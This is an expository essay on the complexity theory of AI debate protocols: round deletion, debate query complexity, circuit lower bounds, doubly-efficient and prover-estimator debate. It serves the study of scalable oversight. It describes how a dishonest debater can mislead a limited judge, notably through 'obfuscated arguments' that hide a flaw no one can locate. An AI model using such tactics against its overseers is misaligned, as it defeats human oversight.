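The results for forgetful provers come from *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995). *Making Games Short* (Feige and Kilian, 1997) settled the two cases with private messages and perfect recall. In a private one-round game, the referee asks each prover one question and gets one answer. Gutoski and Wu call this two turns in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems* (2010) because they count the question and the answer separately.

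One private round is therefore as powerful as polynomially many public ones. Polynomially many private rounds are more powerful unless PSPACE equals EXP, which most complexity theorists doubt but nobody has ruled out. When Gutoski wrote in 2010, the power of a fixed number of turns greater than two was open.

Gutoski and Wu show that if the referee's questions are only public coin tosses, polynomially many rounds decide only problems in PSPACE. Random questions can't depend on what the other prover has said, so the referee can finish its conversation with one prover before starting with the other. Many private rounds can go beyond PSPACE only because the referee chooses its questions to each prover based on the other's answers, while keeping some of those answers hidden.

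A round can affect the outcome of these games even if the referee ignores every reply in it. Suppose we add announcements to a private game for a problem in EXP, telling both provers everything said so far. The referee asks the same questions and applies the same rule, but the game now has public messages and can decide only problems in PSPACE. If PSPACE and EXP differ, the announcements must change the outcome of some games, so removing them must too.

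### An assumed message has to be legal

In the bit-by-bit model, either bit is always a legal message. In a practical debate, the software that relays messages might enforce format rules. The honest prover must then assume a message that the software would have let through, and it must be able to find one.

Suppose Bob must open by naming a proper factor of a very large number, and the software checks it by division. The verifier never reads the factor, but Alice uses it to answer a later question. She is fast against every opponent the software accepts, because Bob has to find the factor for her. If a designer deletes the opening, Alice must find a factor herself. She can do this with unlimited computing power, but may fail if her time is limited.

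Software can also tie one message to another. If Bob has to name a gate early and the software makes him repeat that name later, the verifier needs to read only the later message. But deleting the early message would let Bob wait to choose until he has seen the rest of Alice's values.

### Limited computing time

Limited computing time alone does no harm if the honest strategy is fast against every opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) require the honest prover to win within a fixed time limit, even against opponents with unlimited time.

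When Alice repairs a deleted round, she does the same computation as in a full debate against an opponent that sent 0 in that round. Her time limit covers that debate, so it covers the shortened one too. The same reasoning applies to an honest Bob.

However, the repair changes when a debater does the work. Suppose Alice needs up to one second per message in a debate of 100 rounds, and a designer deletes the first 40 rounds. She may then need 41 seconds before her first message, although the whole debate still takes her at most 100 seconds. A time limit on each message could therefore rule out the repair even if a limit on the whole debate would not.

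Deleting rounds doesn't reduce the honest prover's computation either. If a designer deletes 93 of the 100 rounds, Alice sends only seven messages but may still have to work out all 100 rounds privately.

### Messages as working memory

A prover that can compute only a little between messages may depend on what it has written. A ten-round debate about the eight-gate circuit from earlier illustrates this. In each of the first eight rounds, both provers note down the value of one gate. In the last two, they walk down the circuit from the output to an input bit. The verifier reads only the four choices in the walk and the input bit where it ends, so by Lemma 3 a designer can delete all eight rounds of notes.

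On the input 011011100, Bob is the honest prover. Alice first moves to gate 6, and Bob has to choose between gates 2 and 3. In his notes, gate 2 is 1 and gate 3 is 0, so he picks gate 2 and goes on to win. If he picked gate 3, Alice would move to x₄, which is 0, and he would lose.

Without his notes, Bob has to evaluate at least one of the two gates before he replies. That is easy here, but in a circuit with a million gates, a single choice may depend on hundreds of thousands of them. If he can evaluate only a few gates per message and can't keep private notes, he may have to guess.

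A private scratchpad would solve Bob's problem, because he can see the whole input and lacks only the space to work on it. It would not help Amy, who cannot see the coin.

Language models resemble Bob in this respect. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, or word fragment, it writes, so it handles longer computations by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) treat a model's written tokens as the record of its computation, and they call the ability to write out such reasoning, possibly at great length, a key requirement and limitation of their approach. If a designer deletes rounds that a model was using for notes, the model needs somewhere else to write them. The judge then sees a shorter debate, but the models may write just as much as before.

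A prover also needs memory if its strategy uses chance. Suppose Alice has again written false values for gates 2 and 7 in the eight-gate debate with a comment round. Bob tosses a coin and writes the result as his comment. He then names gate 2 (code 001) if the result was 0 or gate 7 (code 110) if it was 1, and he wins in both cases.

If a designer deletes the comment round, Bob has to toss the coin once in private and remember the result. A model that started afresh from the transcript for each bit might toss the coin again each time. It would then be equally likely to send any of the eight possible codes, only two of which name a faulty gate, so its chance of winning would fall from 100% to 25%.

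### Opponents the prover has prepared for

Some protocols, including prover-estimator debate, promise only that each dishonest strategy has some winning counter-strategy. This weaker promise survives the deletion as well.

Any strategy that a dishonest Bob might use in the shortened debate becomes a strategy for the full debate if he sends 0 in the missing round and ignores whatever Alice sends there. By the promise, Alice has a strategy that beats this longer version. She can use it in the shortened debate by simulating her own message and assuming that Bob sent 0. She may still need a different strategy for each Bob, as she did before the deletion.

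A trained model may have no such guarantee. Suppose Alice's comment was 1 every time Bob trained on the eight-gate debate, and he learned to name a faulty gate after seeing a 1. Nothing in his training shows what he would do after a 0. If a designer deletes the comment round and has him assume a 0, he might name any gate.

Bob would be safer assuming a 1, but a familiar message doesn't always lead to a familiar position. Each prover imagines the missing round for itself, and the two versions may not match. If a prover's comments always announced its next move in training, its opponent could now assume one comment and then see a move that never followed that comment in training. A strategy that beats every opponent can handle this combination, but a trained strategy may not. Developers could avoid the problem by training the models on the shortened debate from the start.

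### Rounds the verifier may read

Even when the provers see everything and have unlimited computing power, a designer can't generally delete rounds that the verifier may read. The *polynomial hierarchy* measures what each extra message adds. Its first level contains questions about whether some string passes a polynomial-time check, or whether all strings do. At the second level, the check takes two strings, one quantified by "there is" and the other by "for every". Each further level adds another string, and the two quantifiers keep alternating.

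For example, one might ask whether there is a circuit with at most 100 gates that agrees with a given larger circuit on every input. This question belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy because it has a "there is" followed by an "every". In a debate, Alice writes down a small circuit, Bob names an input on which the two differ, and the judge runs both circuits on that input. If a designer deleted Bob's message, a judge with no other way to compare the circuits might have to try every input.

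As Drucker explains, debates with a fixed number k of messages decide exactly the problems in the kth level of the hierarchy. Since a round has two messages, ten rounds reach level 20. This requires long enough messages. If each were a single bit, ten rounds would have only 2²⁰ possible transcripts, about a million, and the judge could check them all without any debaters.

If a designer could always cut debates with polynomially many messages down to ten rounds, PSPACE would equal level 20 of the polynomial hierarchy, and so would every level above it. Complexity theorists think this is very unlikely, though they can't rule it out.

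The same argument shows why a designer can't delete every round that the verifier doesn't read in one run. In the debates of Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, the verifier skips almost every round, but its coin tosses determine which ones. If a designer could keep only a constant number of rounds, all of PSPACE would again be contained in one level of the hierarchy. Lemma 3 avoids this because the number of rounds it keeps can grow with the length of the input.

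## How few queries does a debate need, and what does removing rounds contribute?

The main theorem of the 2026 paper identifies the problems that a verifier can judge with very few queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)},

where O(log n) means at most a constant times log n, and the constant may be larger for some problems than for others. One half of the proof adds rounds to a debate so that the verifier can read less of it. The other half has to limit the number of rounds, and for that it relies on Lemma 3.

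### Why the theorem needs advice

*PSPACE/poly* is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and *advice*, an extra string of at most polynomial length. The advice depends only on the input length n, so it is the same for all 2ⁿ inputs of that length. It has to exist, but no algorithm needs to be able to compute it.

The theorem needs advice because DQC is defined separately for each input length. Suppose we number all computer programs, and let fₙ output 1 on every n-bit input if the nth program eventually halts, and 0 otherwise. For any given n, fₙ is constant, so some verifier computes it without any queries, and DQC(fₙ) is 0. But no algorithm can compute the right constant for every n, because that would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. One bit of advice per input length is enough to supply the constant. PSPACE without advice contains only decidable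 problems, so it can't include every problem with low DQC.

### Debating the verifier's own work

Irving and colleagues showed that every problem in PSPACE has a debate with polynomially many messages and a polynomial-time judge. That judge may read the whole debate and the whole input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce this reading by having the provers do the judge's work as well.

The judge's rule is a function V of the input and the transcript. It takes polynomial time to compute, so a circuit with some polynomial number m of gates can compute it. The new debate goes like this:

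1. Alice and Bob hold the original debate.
2. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit for V, applied to the debate they have just had.
3. Bob names one gate, and the verifier checks it by the rules of error-pointing.

If f(x) = 0, an honest Alice wins the original debate, so V outputs 0. If f(x) = 1, an honest Bob wins it, so V outputs 1. Either way, the honest prover can then win the dispute about V's output by error-pointing. This is Lemma 8, and it gives

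DQC(f) ≤ log m + 3.

The two-round toy game from the beginning is small enough to try this on. Alice, as Prover 0, wins if her second bit equals Bob's first bit (when she opened with 0) or his second bit (when she opened with 1). Four gates compute the verdict. Suppose Alice opens with 0, Bob says 1, Alice mistakenly answers 0, and Bob ends with 0. Bob has won the original game, and Alice tries to hide it.

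| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (NOT α₁) AND β₁ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | α₁ AND β₂ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | gate 1 OR gate 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (output) | gate 3 XOR α₂ | 1 | 0 |

Bob names gate 4. The verifier reads the two bits of his code, Alice's values for gates 4 and 3, and α₂ from the original game. Since 1 XOR 0 is 1, Alice's 0 for gate 4 is wrong and Bob wins.

That took five queries. The original verifier needed only three, because it could read α₁ and α₂ and then whichever of Bob's bits mattered. Lemma 8 saves queries only when the original verifier read much more than the logarithm of its circuit size. Applying the lemma again to its own result doesn't help, because a verifier that makes ℓ queries may need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates. The logarithm of that is ℓ again, so a second application can add three queries and save none.

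For a problem in PSPACE, m is at most nᶜ for some constant c, so c log n + 3 queries are enough. If the problem comes with advice, the designer can build the advice into the circuit. This proves Lemma 10, the first half of the theorem. In their introduction, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the result as debate in O(log n) "steps", but they must mean queries. The debate is now longer, because Alice writes m extra bits.

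### Why long debates are no stronger

The other half is to show that every function f with DQC(f) ≤ a log n, for some constant a, is in PSPACE/poly. DQC doesn't limit the number of rounds, so the verifier might make only a few queries in a debate of 2ⁿ rounds. A machine with polynomial memory couldn't store even one transcript of such a debate, so it couldn't use the obvious method of computing the debate's value one branch at a time.

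Lemma 3 solves this problem. After the designer deletes all never-queried rounds, at most 2^ℓ remain, where ℓ = a log n, and

2^(a log n) = nᵃ.

(The printed proof has 2ᵏ here, but the correct term must be 2^ℓ.) So any debate with O(log n) queries has an equivalent debate with polynomially many rounds, however long the original was.

The machine also needs the verifier's rule. After every possible sequence of answers, the verifier either reads another position or gives its verdict, so a look-up table can describe the rule completely. Here is the table for the debate about x₁ AND x₂ with its idle first round removed. Alice's one remaining message, α, names an input bit.

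| Answers so far | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| None | Reads α |
| 0 | Reads x₁ |
| 1 | Reads x₂ |
| 0, 0 | Outputs 0 |
| 0, 1 | Outputs 1 |
| 1, 0 | Outputs 0 |
| 1, 1 | Outputs 1 |

With ℓ queries, the table has at most 2^(ℓ+1) − 1 rows, which is less than 2nᵃ. For n = 1,024 and a = 2, the verifier makes up to 20 queries, and the debate has at most 1,048,576 rounds. The table then has at most 2,097,151 rows, which fit into about three megabytes. A table of f itself would need 2¹⁰²⁴ rows.

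Brown-Cohen and colleagues supply the look-up table as the advice. The machine stores the table together with one transcript and works backwards from the verdicts to find the value of the shorter debate, which completes the proof of Lemma 11 and the theorem. The machine needs only this value and never runs the repaired strategies, so the amount the honest prover would have to simulate in private doesn't matter here, even if the original debate had 2ⁿ rounds.

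The limit of 2^ℓ rounds is useful here only because ℓ is so small. If the verifier could make (log n)² queries, Lemma 3 would allow n^(log n) rounds, a number that grows faster than any polynomial in n. For n = 1,024, that is 2¹⁰⁰ rounds.

Some problems don't need the table as advice. If a single polynomial-time program computes the verifier's next query from n and the answers so far, the machine can run through all of the roughly nᵃ possible answer sequences, list every position the verifier might read, and ignore the other rounds. The problem is then in PSPACE itself.

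### The fewest possible queries

A verifier with ℓ queries can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions, and if f depends on all n input bits, these must include all of them. Corollary 4 follows:

DQC(f) > log n.

Nineteen queries can reach at most 524,287 input positions, and 20 can reach up to 1,048,575, so any function that depends on all of its million input bits needs at least 20 queries. For some of these functions, 20 queries are enough even without a debate. One such function is computed by a decision tree of depth 20 that reads a different input bit at each of its million branching points.

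This lower bound only counts input bits, so it doesn't depend on deleting rounds. Lemma 3 allows a second counting argument, which shows that most functions need far more queries. With at most 2^ℓ rounds, a verifier has at most n + 2^(ℓ+1) positions to choose from at each of its 2^ℓ − 1 branching points, and 2^ℓ verdicts to set. For ℓ up to n, there are therefore at most 2^(2^ℓ · (n + 3)) different verifiers. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions of n bits, and each verifier decides only one, so most functions need at least about n − log n queries. Without a limit on the number of rounds, there would be infinitely many verifiers, and this argument would give no lower bound.

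Most functions of a million bits need at least 999,980 queries in a debate. Debate hardly helps with these functions, because a verifier could read the whole input with a million queries and no provers.

### Does a million-bit input need 20 queries?

In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit input requires "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. Twenty is the base-2 logarithm of a million, rounded up, so it is the minimum for any function that depends on the whole input. But the number of queries they prove sufficient, log m + 3, depends on the size of the circuit.

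| Gates in the circuit | Queries that are sufficient | Time for Alice to write the gate values at a billion bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| n = 10⁶ | 23 | A thousandth of a second |
| n² = 10¹² | 43 | 17 minutes |
| n³ = 10¹⁸ | 63 | 32 years |

The circuit can compute either f or, by Lemma 8, the verifier of some debate about f. Deciding whether the number of ones is odd takes 999,999 exclusive-or gates, so its DQC is between 20 and 23. Drucker gives typical circuit sizes for harder problems. There is a debate for deciding whether a formula of alternating "for every" and "there exists" is true, and its verifier circuit grows only in proportion to n. For a problem solvable with memory S, the circuit has about S² gates, apart from logarithmic factors. A problem that needs about as much memory as its input would therefore be near the second row of the table.

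The complexity of the problem affects the number of queries. A circuit of nᶜ gates requires c log n + 3 queries, where c can be any constant. Even 63 queries are very few for a million-bit input, and the length of what Alice has to write is a much larger burden. Outside PSPACE/poly, the figure of 20 can be too low by a factor of almost 50,000.

### A link to circuit size

If a circuit with m gates computes f, then DQC(f) is at most log m + 3, so a function with a high DQC can't have a small circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show in Corollary 7 that if some problem in NP has DQC(f) ≥ log n + 6, its circuits need at least 8n gates, because log m + 3 ≥ log n + 6 implies m ≥ 8n.

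Nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs even eight gates per input bit. Li and Yang (2021) explain in *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions* that a simple counting argument shows almost every function needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates. It is difficult to prove this for a particular function that someone can describe.

The best known lower bound depends on which gates the circuit may use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a bound of about 5n, which Iwama and Morizumi proved in 2002 for circuits without exclusive-or gates. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) points out that such circuits need as many gates as AND/OR circuits in which negation is free. Computing the parity of n bits requires 3(n − 1) gates in these circuits, according to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), but only n − 1 if exclusive-or gates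 are allowed.

Error-pointing works with any two-input gate, so the relevant record is the lower one, for circuits that may use all such gates. Li and Yang raised it to 3.1n, and a 2026 preprint by Mishra and Santhanam raised it again. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives their bound as about 3.5n. Yianni and Allahyar's *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) gives it as 4n − O(log n), possibly from a later version of the preprint.

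Corollary 7 also ignores rounding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the number of gates as a power of two, but Bob's code must have a whole number of bits, and naming one of 4,097 gates takes 13 bits, the same as naming one of 8,192. For n = 1,024, a DQC of 16 therefore proves only that the circuit has at least 4,097 gates, barely more than 4n. That would still be a record, by a very small margin, for circuits that can use any two-input gate. With log n + 7 queries, the conclusion that the circuit has more than 8n gates holds for every n.

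Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that proving a fairly simple bound on DQC might lead to a better circuit lower bound. They also mention that all efficiently computable functions might instead have extremely low DQC. Lemma 8 gives some reason for pessimism about the first possibility. If DQC(f) is high, then f needs a large circuit, and so does the verifier in every possible debate about f, even with the provers' help. A lower bound on DQC is therefore a much stronger statement than a circuit lower bound for f alone, and presumably harder to prove.

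3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of three-part clauses. Most complexity theorists expect it to need circuits larger than any polynomial, although the best lower bound Yianni and Allahyar prove for their encoding is about 2.43n. In a debate, Prover 1 writes down an assignment and the verifier's circuit only has to check it, so the DQC of 3-SAT is low regardless of the circuit size needed to decide it.

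### Would tossing coins help?

A verifier that tosses coins can sometimes use fewer queries if occasional errors are acceptable. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it still needs at least log n − 3 queries if f depends on all its bits and the verifier errs with probability at most 1/3 (Theorem 13). In their setting, the verifier uses coins to evaluate V without reading everything V depends on, while the provers and V itself stay deterministic.

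Their proof plays the honest strategy for one input against the honest strategy for another. Since f depends on xᵢ, there are two inputs w and w′ that differ only in bit i and have f(w) = 0 and f(w′) = 1. Alice plays as she would on w, and Bob plays as he would on w′:

α₁ = A(w), β₁ = B(w′, α₁), α₂ = A(w, α₁, β₁), β₂ = B(w′, α₁, β₁, α₂), …

Alice argues as if the input is w, and Bob argues as if it is w′, which differs from w only in the bit xᵢ. Each replies to what the other has actually said. Whichever input is real, one prover is honest and the other is lying about xᵢ. An honest strategy beats every opponent, including one that lies about a bit, so Alice must win on w and Bob must win on w′. The transcript is the same in both cases, so the verifier can only tell them apart by reading xᵢ.

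In the one-round debate about x₁ AND x₂, let w = 01 and w′ = 11. Alice argues as if the input is w and names x₁. Bob argues as if it is w′, but his message makes no difference. The verifier reads x₁, which is 0 if the input is w and 1 if it is w′. If w is 10 instead, Alice names x₂.

This works only because the strategies are adaptive and complete. Alice's strategy for w has a reply to whatever Bob says, even if his message makes sense only for w′. Without such strategies, half of a debate about w generally wouldn't fit with half of a debate about w′, because a prover's replies in one may answer messages that nobody sent in the other.

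Repeating this for every bit i gives n transcripts, each paired with two inputs. A randomized verifier is a random choice among deterministic verifiers, so if it errs at most a third of the time on each of these 2n cases, at least one of the deterministic verifiers errs on at most a third of them. With fewer than log n − 3 queries, that verifier can reach fewer than n/8 of the input bits. For each of the remaining bits, at least 7n/8 of them, it gives the same verdict in both cases and gets one wrong. It therefore errs on at least 7n/8 of the 2n cases, or about 44%, which exceeds the one-third limit.

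For a million bits, log n − 3 means at least 17 queries, but the argument can give a slightly higher bound. To keep the error below 1/3, the verifier must be able to reach a third of the input bits, which takes 19 queries. By this argument, tossing coins lowers the minimum by at most one query, from 20 to 19.

Theorem 14 goes in the other direction and turns a verifier with coins into one without. Newman's theorem, a standard result about saving random bits, replaces the coins with a majority vote among 12(2k + n) deterministic decision trees. Alice then writes out the whole vote as a circuit, and Bob points to an error. If the randomised verifier made q queries, the new one needs fewer than

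q + log(2k + n) + 10.

With a million input bits, a million rounds and q = 20, this comes to about 50 queries.

This bound depends on the number of rounds k, which DQC otherwise ignores. With 2ⁿ rounds, the bound exceeds n and is useless. Deleting rounds first doesn't necessarily help, because Lemma 3 limits the remaining rounds only by the number of queries the deterministic verifier makes, which may be much larger than q. The claim that randomness doesn't help is therefore safe for PSPACE/poly, where order log n queries are sufficient and, for functions that depend on all their bits, necessary. Even there, the claim is about the order of growth, not the exact number of queries.

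### How a constant number of bits can be enough

The lower bound seems to conflict with a 1995 result. Condon and colleagues showed that, for any problem in PSPACE, the verifier needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate. They call such a debate a *probabilistically checkable debate system* and compare its verifier to a voter too busy to catch more than a few sound bites. Their construction has two stages.

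The first stage limits the verifier to a few whole rounds. Two players take turns setting the n variables of a formula, with one of them trying to make it true. A complete strategy is too large to write down, so in each round a player writes only the part that its opponent has asked about so far. The opponent asks by writing a sequence of moves, and the player answers with its own next move. An honest player never changes an earlier answer, so each of its messages contains all its previous ones.

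At the end, the verifier reads each player's last message. These two messages have exactly one line of play in common. If that line sets all n variables, the verifier evaluates the formula. If it is shorter, at least one player has stalled or contradicted its earlier messages. The verifier then reads a random earlier round and the one before it, and checks whether both are consistent with the final messages and which player failed to continue. With g rounds, a dishonest player goes undetected with probability at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3). For 100 variables and 2,003 rounds, that is just under 10%.

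In the second stage, the verifier goes from reading whole rounds to reading single bits. The players write their moves in an error-correcting code, so the encodings of any two different moves differ in many places. One player then adds a proof for every possible outcome of the verifier's coin tosses, in a format that the verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits.

The lower bound of log n still stands, because Condon and colleagues count different things.

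| | Debate query complexity | Probabilistically checkable debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a bit of the debate | One query | One query |
| Reading a bit of the input | One query | Free |
| Coin tosses | None | Order log n, free |
| What determines where the verifier looks | The bits it has already read | The input and the coins |
| Wrong verdicts | Never | With limited probability when the answer is no |
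| Verifier's computing time | Unlimited | Polynomial |
| Queries for problems in PSPACE | Order log n | A constant number |

In the proof of Theorem 13, the verifier has to find the one input bit that distinguishes two cases. The argument fails for a verifier that already has the whole input, because it can distinguish the cases without a query. To decide whether a million bits contain an odd number of ones, Condon and colleagues' verifier can count the ones and ignore the debate, while under DQC the verifier needs at least 20 queries.

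The verifier needs few queries partly because it has free access to the input, and partly because its coin tosses let it avoid the log m queries it would otherwise need to read Bob's code. Condon and colleagues note that without coins, a constant number of debate bits would be enough only for problems in P, which the verifier could solve by itself.

Drucker's improved version makes the comparison quite close. If the original debate has a verifier circuit with s gates, Drucker's verifier tosses log s coins plus a small extra number, and reads a constant number of bits. Error-pointing on the same circuit takes log s + 3 queries and no coins. For a million gates, Drucker's verifier tosses about 20 coins and a few more, while error-pointing takes 23 queries. Drucker also shows that using a constant fraction fewer coins in general would require a huge algorithmic breakthrough. Tossing a coin is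 easier than reading a bit, but coins pick a random place to check, so the players need an encoding that spreads every mistake over many places. Error-pointing doesn't need this encoding because Bob can point to a single wrong bit.

### A query is one bit

None of these numbers measures how many questions a person would have to answer. If a contract clause has 500 characters of eight bits each, reading it takes 4,000 queries. In a debate about a million-gate circuit, 20 of the 23 bits only identify a gate. The other three are the values that the verifier compares, and it never judges whether a clause is fair.

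Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) count human judgments instead, so asking a person about a whole clause is one query. Under suitable assumptions, a constant number of these queries is enough to check any polynomial-time computation that relies on human judgment. The two measures can differ greatly for the same debate, and a low count on one doesn't imply a low count on the other.

The number of queries also depends on whose queries are counted. Li and colleagues consider arguments that split a claim into q sub-claims, split each of those again, and so on for d levels, until a person can judge the last ones directly. They prove that finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ human judgments, where ρ measures how few wrong sub-claims can change an answer. If each answer is a majority vote among 99 sub-claims, two thirds of which support it, ρ is about 4, so three levels need on the order of 64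 judgments. Li and colleagues mention that the 2023 protocol would need only one. The numbers differ because their lower bound treats the judge and the honest debater as a single checker, so it includes every judgment the debater needs to find the flaw. In the 2023 protocol, the judge makes one judgment, but the debaters may have to go through all 99³ sub-claims, almost a million, before they know which one to show.

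## Can debaters with limited computing power plan ahead?

The limits on queries in the last section assume provers with unlimited computing time. In a debate of 50 rounds with one bit per message, a prover that works backwards from the verdicts may have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ transcripts. At a billion transcripts per second, that would take about 40 trillion years. Finding a winning strategy this way takes much more computation than simulating a deleted round with a strategy the prover already has.

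A protocol for real models therefore has to make the honest moves easy to find, preferably without any search through possible replies.

### Honest moves without a search

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) call their solution *doubly-efficient debate*, in which Alice defends a claim and Bob disputes it. Three quantities describe a protocol: the honest prover's running time, the verifier's running time, and the number q of questions the verifier asks the human-judgment oracle. If the claim is true, an honest Alice must win with probability at least c, whatever strategy Bob uses. If the claim is false, an honest Bob must keep Alice's probability of winning at or below s, whatever strategy she uses. The threshold c is above one half, and s is below it.

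The dishonest prover still has unlimited time. The protocol is doubly efficient if the honest prover runs in time polynomial in the input length, the verifier runs in at most linear time, and q grows more slowly than the input length or, ideally, stays constant.

Their Theorem 5.1 covers any computation that takes T steps, uses S bits of memory, and may consult human judgment. The honest prover needs time of order T log T, the verifier needs time of order S log T, and a constant number of human judgments is enough. The protocol is the halving method from earlier, in which Alice states the machine's memory at the midpoint and Bob picks the half that contains a mistake.

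Suppose a computation takes a million steps and uses 1,000 bits of memory. An honest Alice runs it once and reads every midpoint from her record. An honest Bob reruns the disputed stretch in each round, and because the stretch halves each time, he needs about two million steps in total. The verifier reads about twenty memory states, or 20,000 bits, and asks for at most one human judgment.

An honest prover doesn't have to plan ahead as either Alice or Bob. Alice's midpoints are facts about the computation and don't depend on what Bob will do next, while Bob only has to find out which half of the current claim is false. A dishonest prover can still lose even if it searches the whole tree of possible debates.

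### When human judgments are random

The same question can get different answers from different people, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the case where each judgment is random. One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw, and three quarters of raters might see such a flaw in a particular study. The debate goes through the plan one bit at a time:

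1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, here 3/4.
2. A separate copy of each debater names a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The system adds the two numbers and drops the whole part of the sum. If the result is at most 3/4, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The verifier then collects many judgments on that one question and rules for Alice if the share of yes answers is close enough to her number.
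5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict.

Alice can't supply the random numbers alone. She could state the correct probability every time and then claim to have drawn whatever result suited her, and Bob would have no false probability to object to. Taking turns and adding their numbers doesn't help either. If Bob says 0.6 and Alice wants the sum to be 0.9, she says 0.3. The copies prevent this because neither sees the other's number. If one number is random, adding any number chosen without knowing it gives an equally random result, so each side can protect itself by drawing honestly. When the researchers checked the theorem with Lean, a program for verifying proofs, they used an outside source of random numbers instead.

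Small errors can still add up. Suppose a plan succeeds only if raters approve all 1,000 of its steps, and they approve each one with probability 99.8%. The plan then succeeds about 14% of the time. If Alice claims 99.98% for every step, each of her numbers is off by less than 0.2 percentage points, but together they imply that the plan succeeds 82% of the time.

The theorem therefore requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if every probability of a yes changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount. Under this condition, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5. The verifier needs on the order of K² judgments, regardless of the computation's length.

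A constant number of samples can still be very large. In the proof, the verifier takes 192 · d² · ln 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1, that is about 20 million judgments on a single question. A sharper proof could presumably reduce this number greatly, but these constants don't indicate how many judgments an experiment would need.

### Arguments too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate requires the honest debater to be able to produce a complete argument whose every step a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 paper, explains why this requirement may be unrealistic. A model may have learned shortcuts from an enormous amount of training data, and justifying one of them to a person could require going back through much of that data.

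Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, and explaining each one to a person takes 1,000 more steps. The full explanation has a million steps. A *recursive* debate would be much shorter. Alice writes down her 1,000 steps, Bob points to a false one, Alice explains only that one, and Bob points to a mistake in the explanation. Alice writes 2,000 steps in total, and a person judges one.

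This saving depends on Bob knowing which of the first 1,000 steps is false. An *obfuscated argument* is one that a dishonest debater has split into many parts so that at least one part is false but neither side can tell which. The standard example uses the product of two secret primes, a number of about 600 digits. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal a factor. Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says that none contains a factor.

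At most two of her 1,000 claims are false. Both debaters know from running the test that there is a mistake, but Bob would have to factor the number to find it, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time. If he picks a range at random, he has at most a 1 in 500 chance of being right, and then Alice splits that range again. If she splits each range into q parts, exactly one of them false, and he keeps picking at random, he reaches the false claim after d levels with probability 1/qᵈ.

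Alice doesn't need to know where the mistake is either. Lying takes her almost no effort here, while refuting the lie may be impossible in practice. The theorem that debate can decide everything in PSPACE doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that Bob can solve every sub-problem.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test Alice. He picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the ranges for their product. If the copy says that no range contains a factor, Bob can show that it made the answer up. A commenter objected that the copy could just say it didn't know. The reply conceded that this would count against Alice only if the two problems were similar enough, and that nobody had found a useful way to define "similar enough".

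Bob also needs a way to produce hard questions together with their answers. He can do this easily for factoring by multiplying primes, but for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, finding even one question and its answer is as hard as solving the problem.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the mistake

In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob says how likely each part of the argument is to be true and Alice has to show where he is wrong, so Bob no longer has to find the mistake himself (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*). The protocol dates from 2025, but the 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem.

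At the start, Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The system draws a yes or no with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer. Each round then goes like this:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims.
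3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The system draws one combination at random and works out whether the current claim would be true in that case. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference and he loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it carries over.

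In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw. The stakes rise each round by a factor ρ, which measures how sensitive the argument is to errors.

The argument is *ρ-stable* at a point if the following holds for every ε: whenever a random change to the true values of the sub-claims alters each one with probability at most ε, it alters the conclusion with probability at most ρ · ε. The 2025 version got this definition wrong by using conditional probabilities for the sub-claims instead of a separate probability for each.

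Suppose a drug works if most of nine studies support it, and six do. At least two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn the result, so ρ is 3. Alice correctly says the drug works, but Bob gives it a probability of only 10%. She says this is too low and lists the nine studies. In a debate with one split, the stakes are 1/3 in this round and 1 in the last.

| What Bob says about the studies | Alice's reward in this round | Alice's reward in the last round |
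|---|---|---|
| The truth | (1 − 0.1) · 1/3 = 0.3 | 0 |
| Probabilities that still give the drug a 10% chance | 0 | At least 0.3 |

In the second row, Bob's probabilities overturn the true result 90% of the time. By stability, his probability for at least one study must then be off by at least 0.9/3 = 0.3, and Alice picks that study for the human judge. If he corrects himself only partly, her two expected rewards still add up to at least 0.3.

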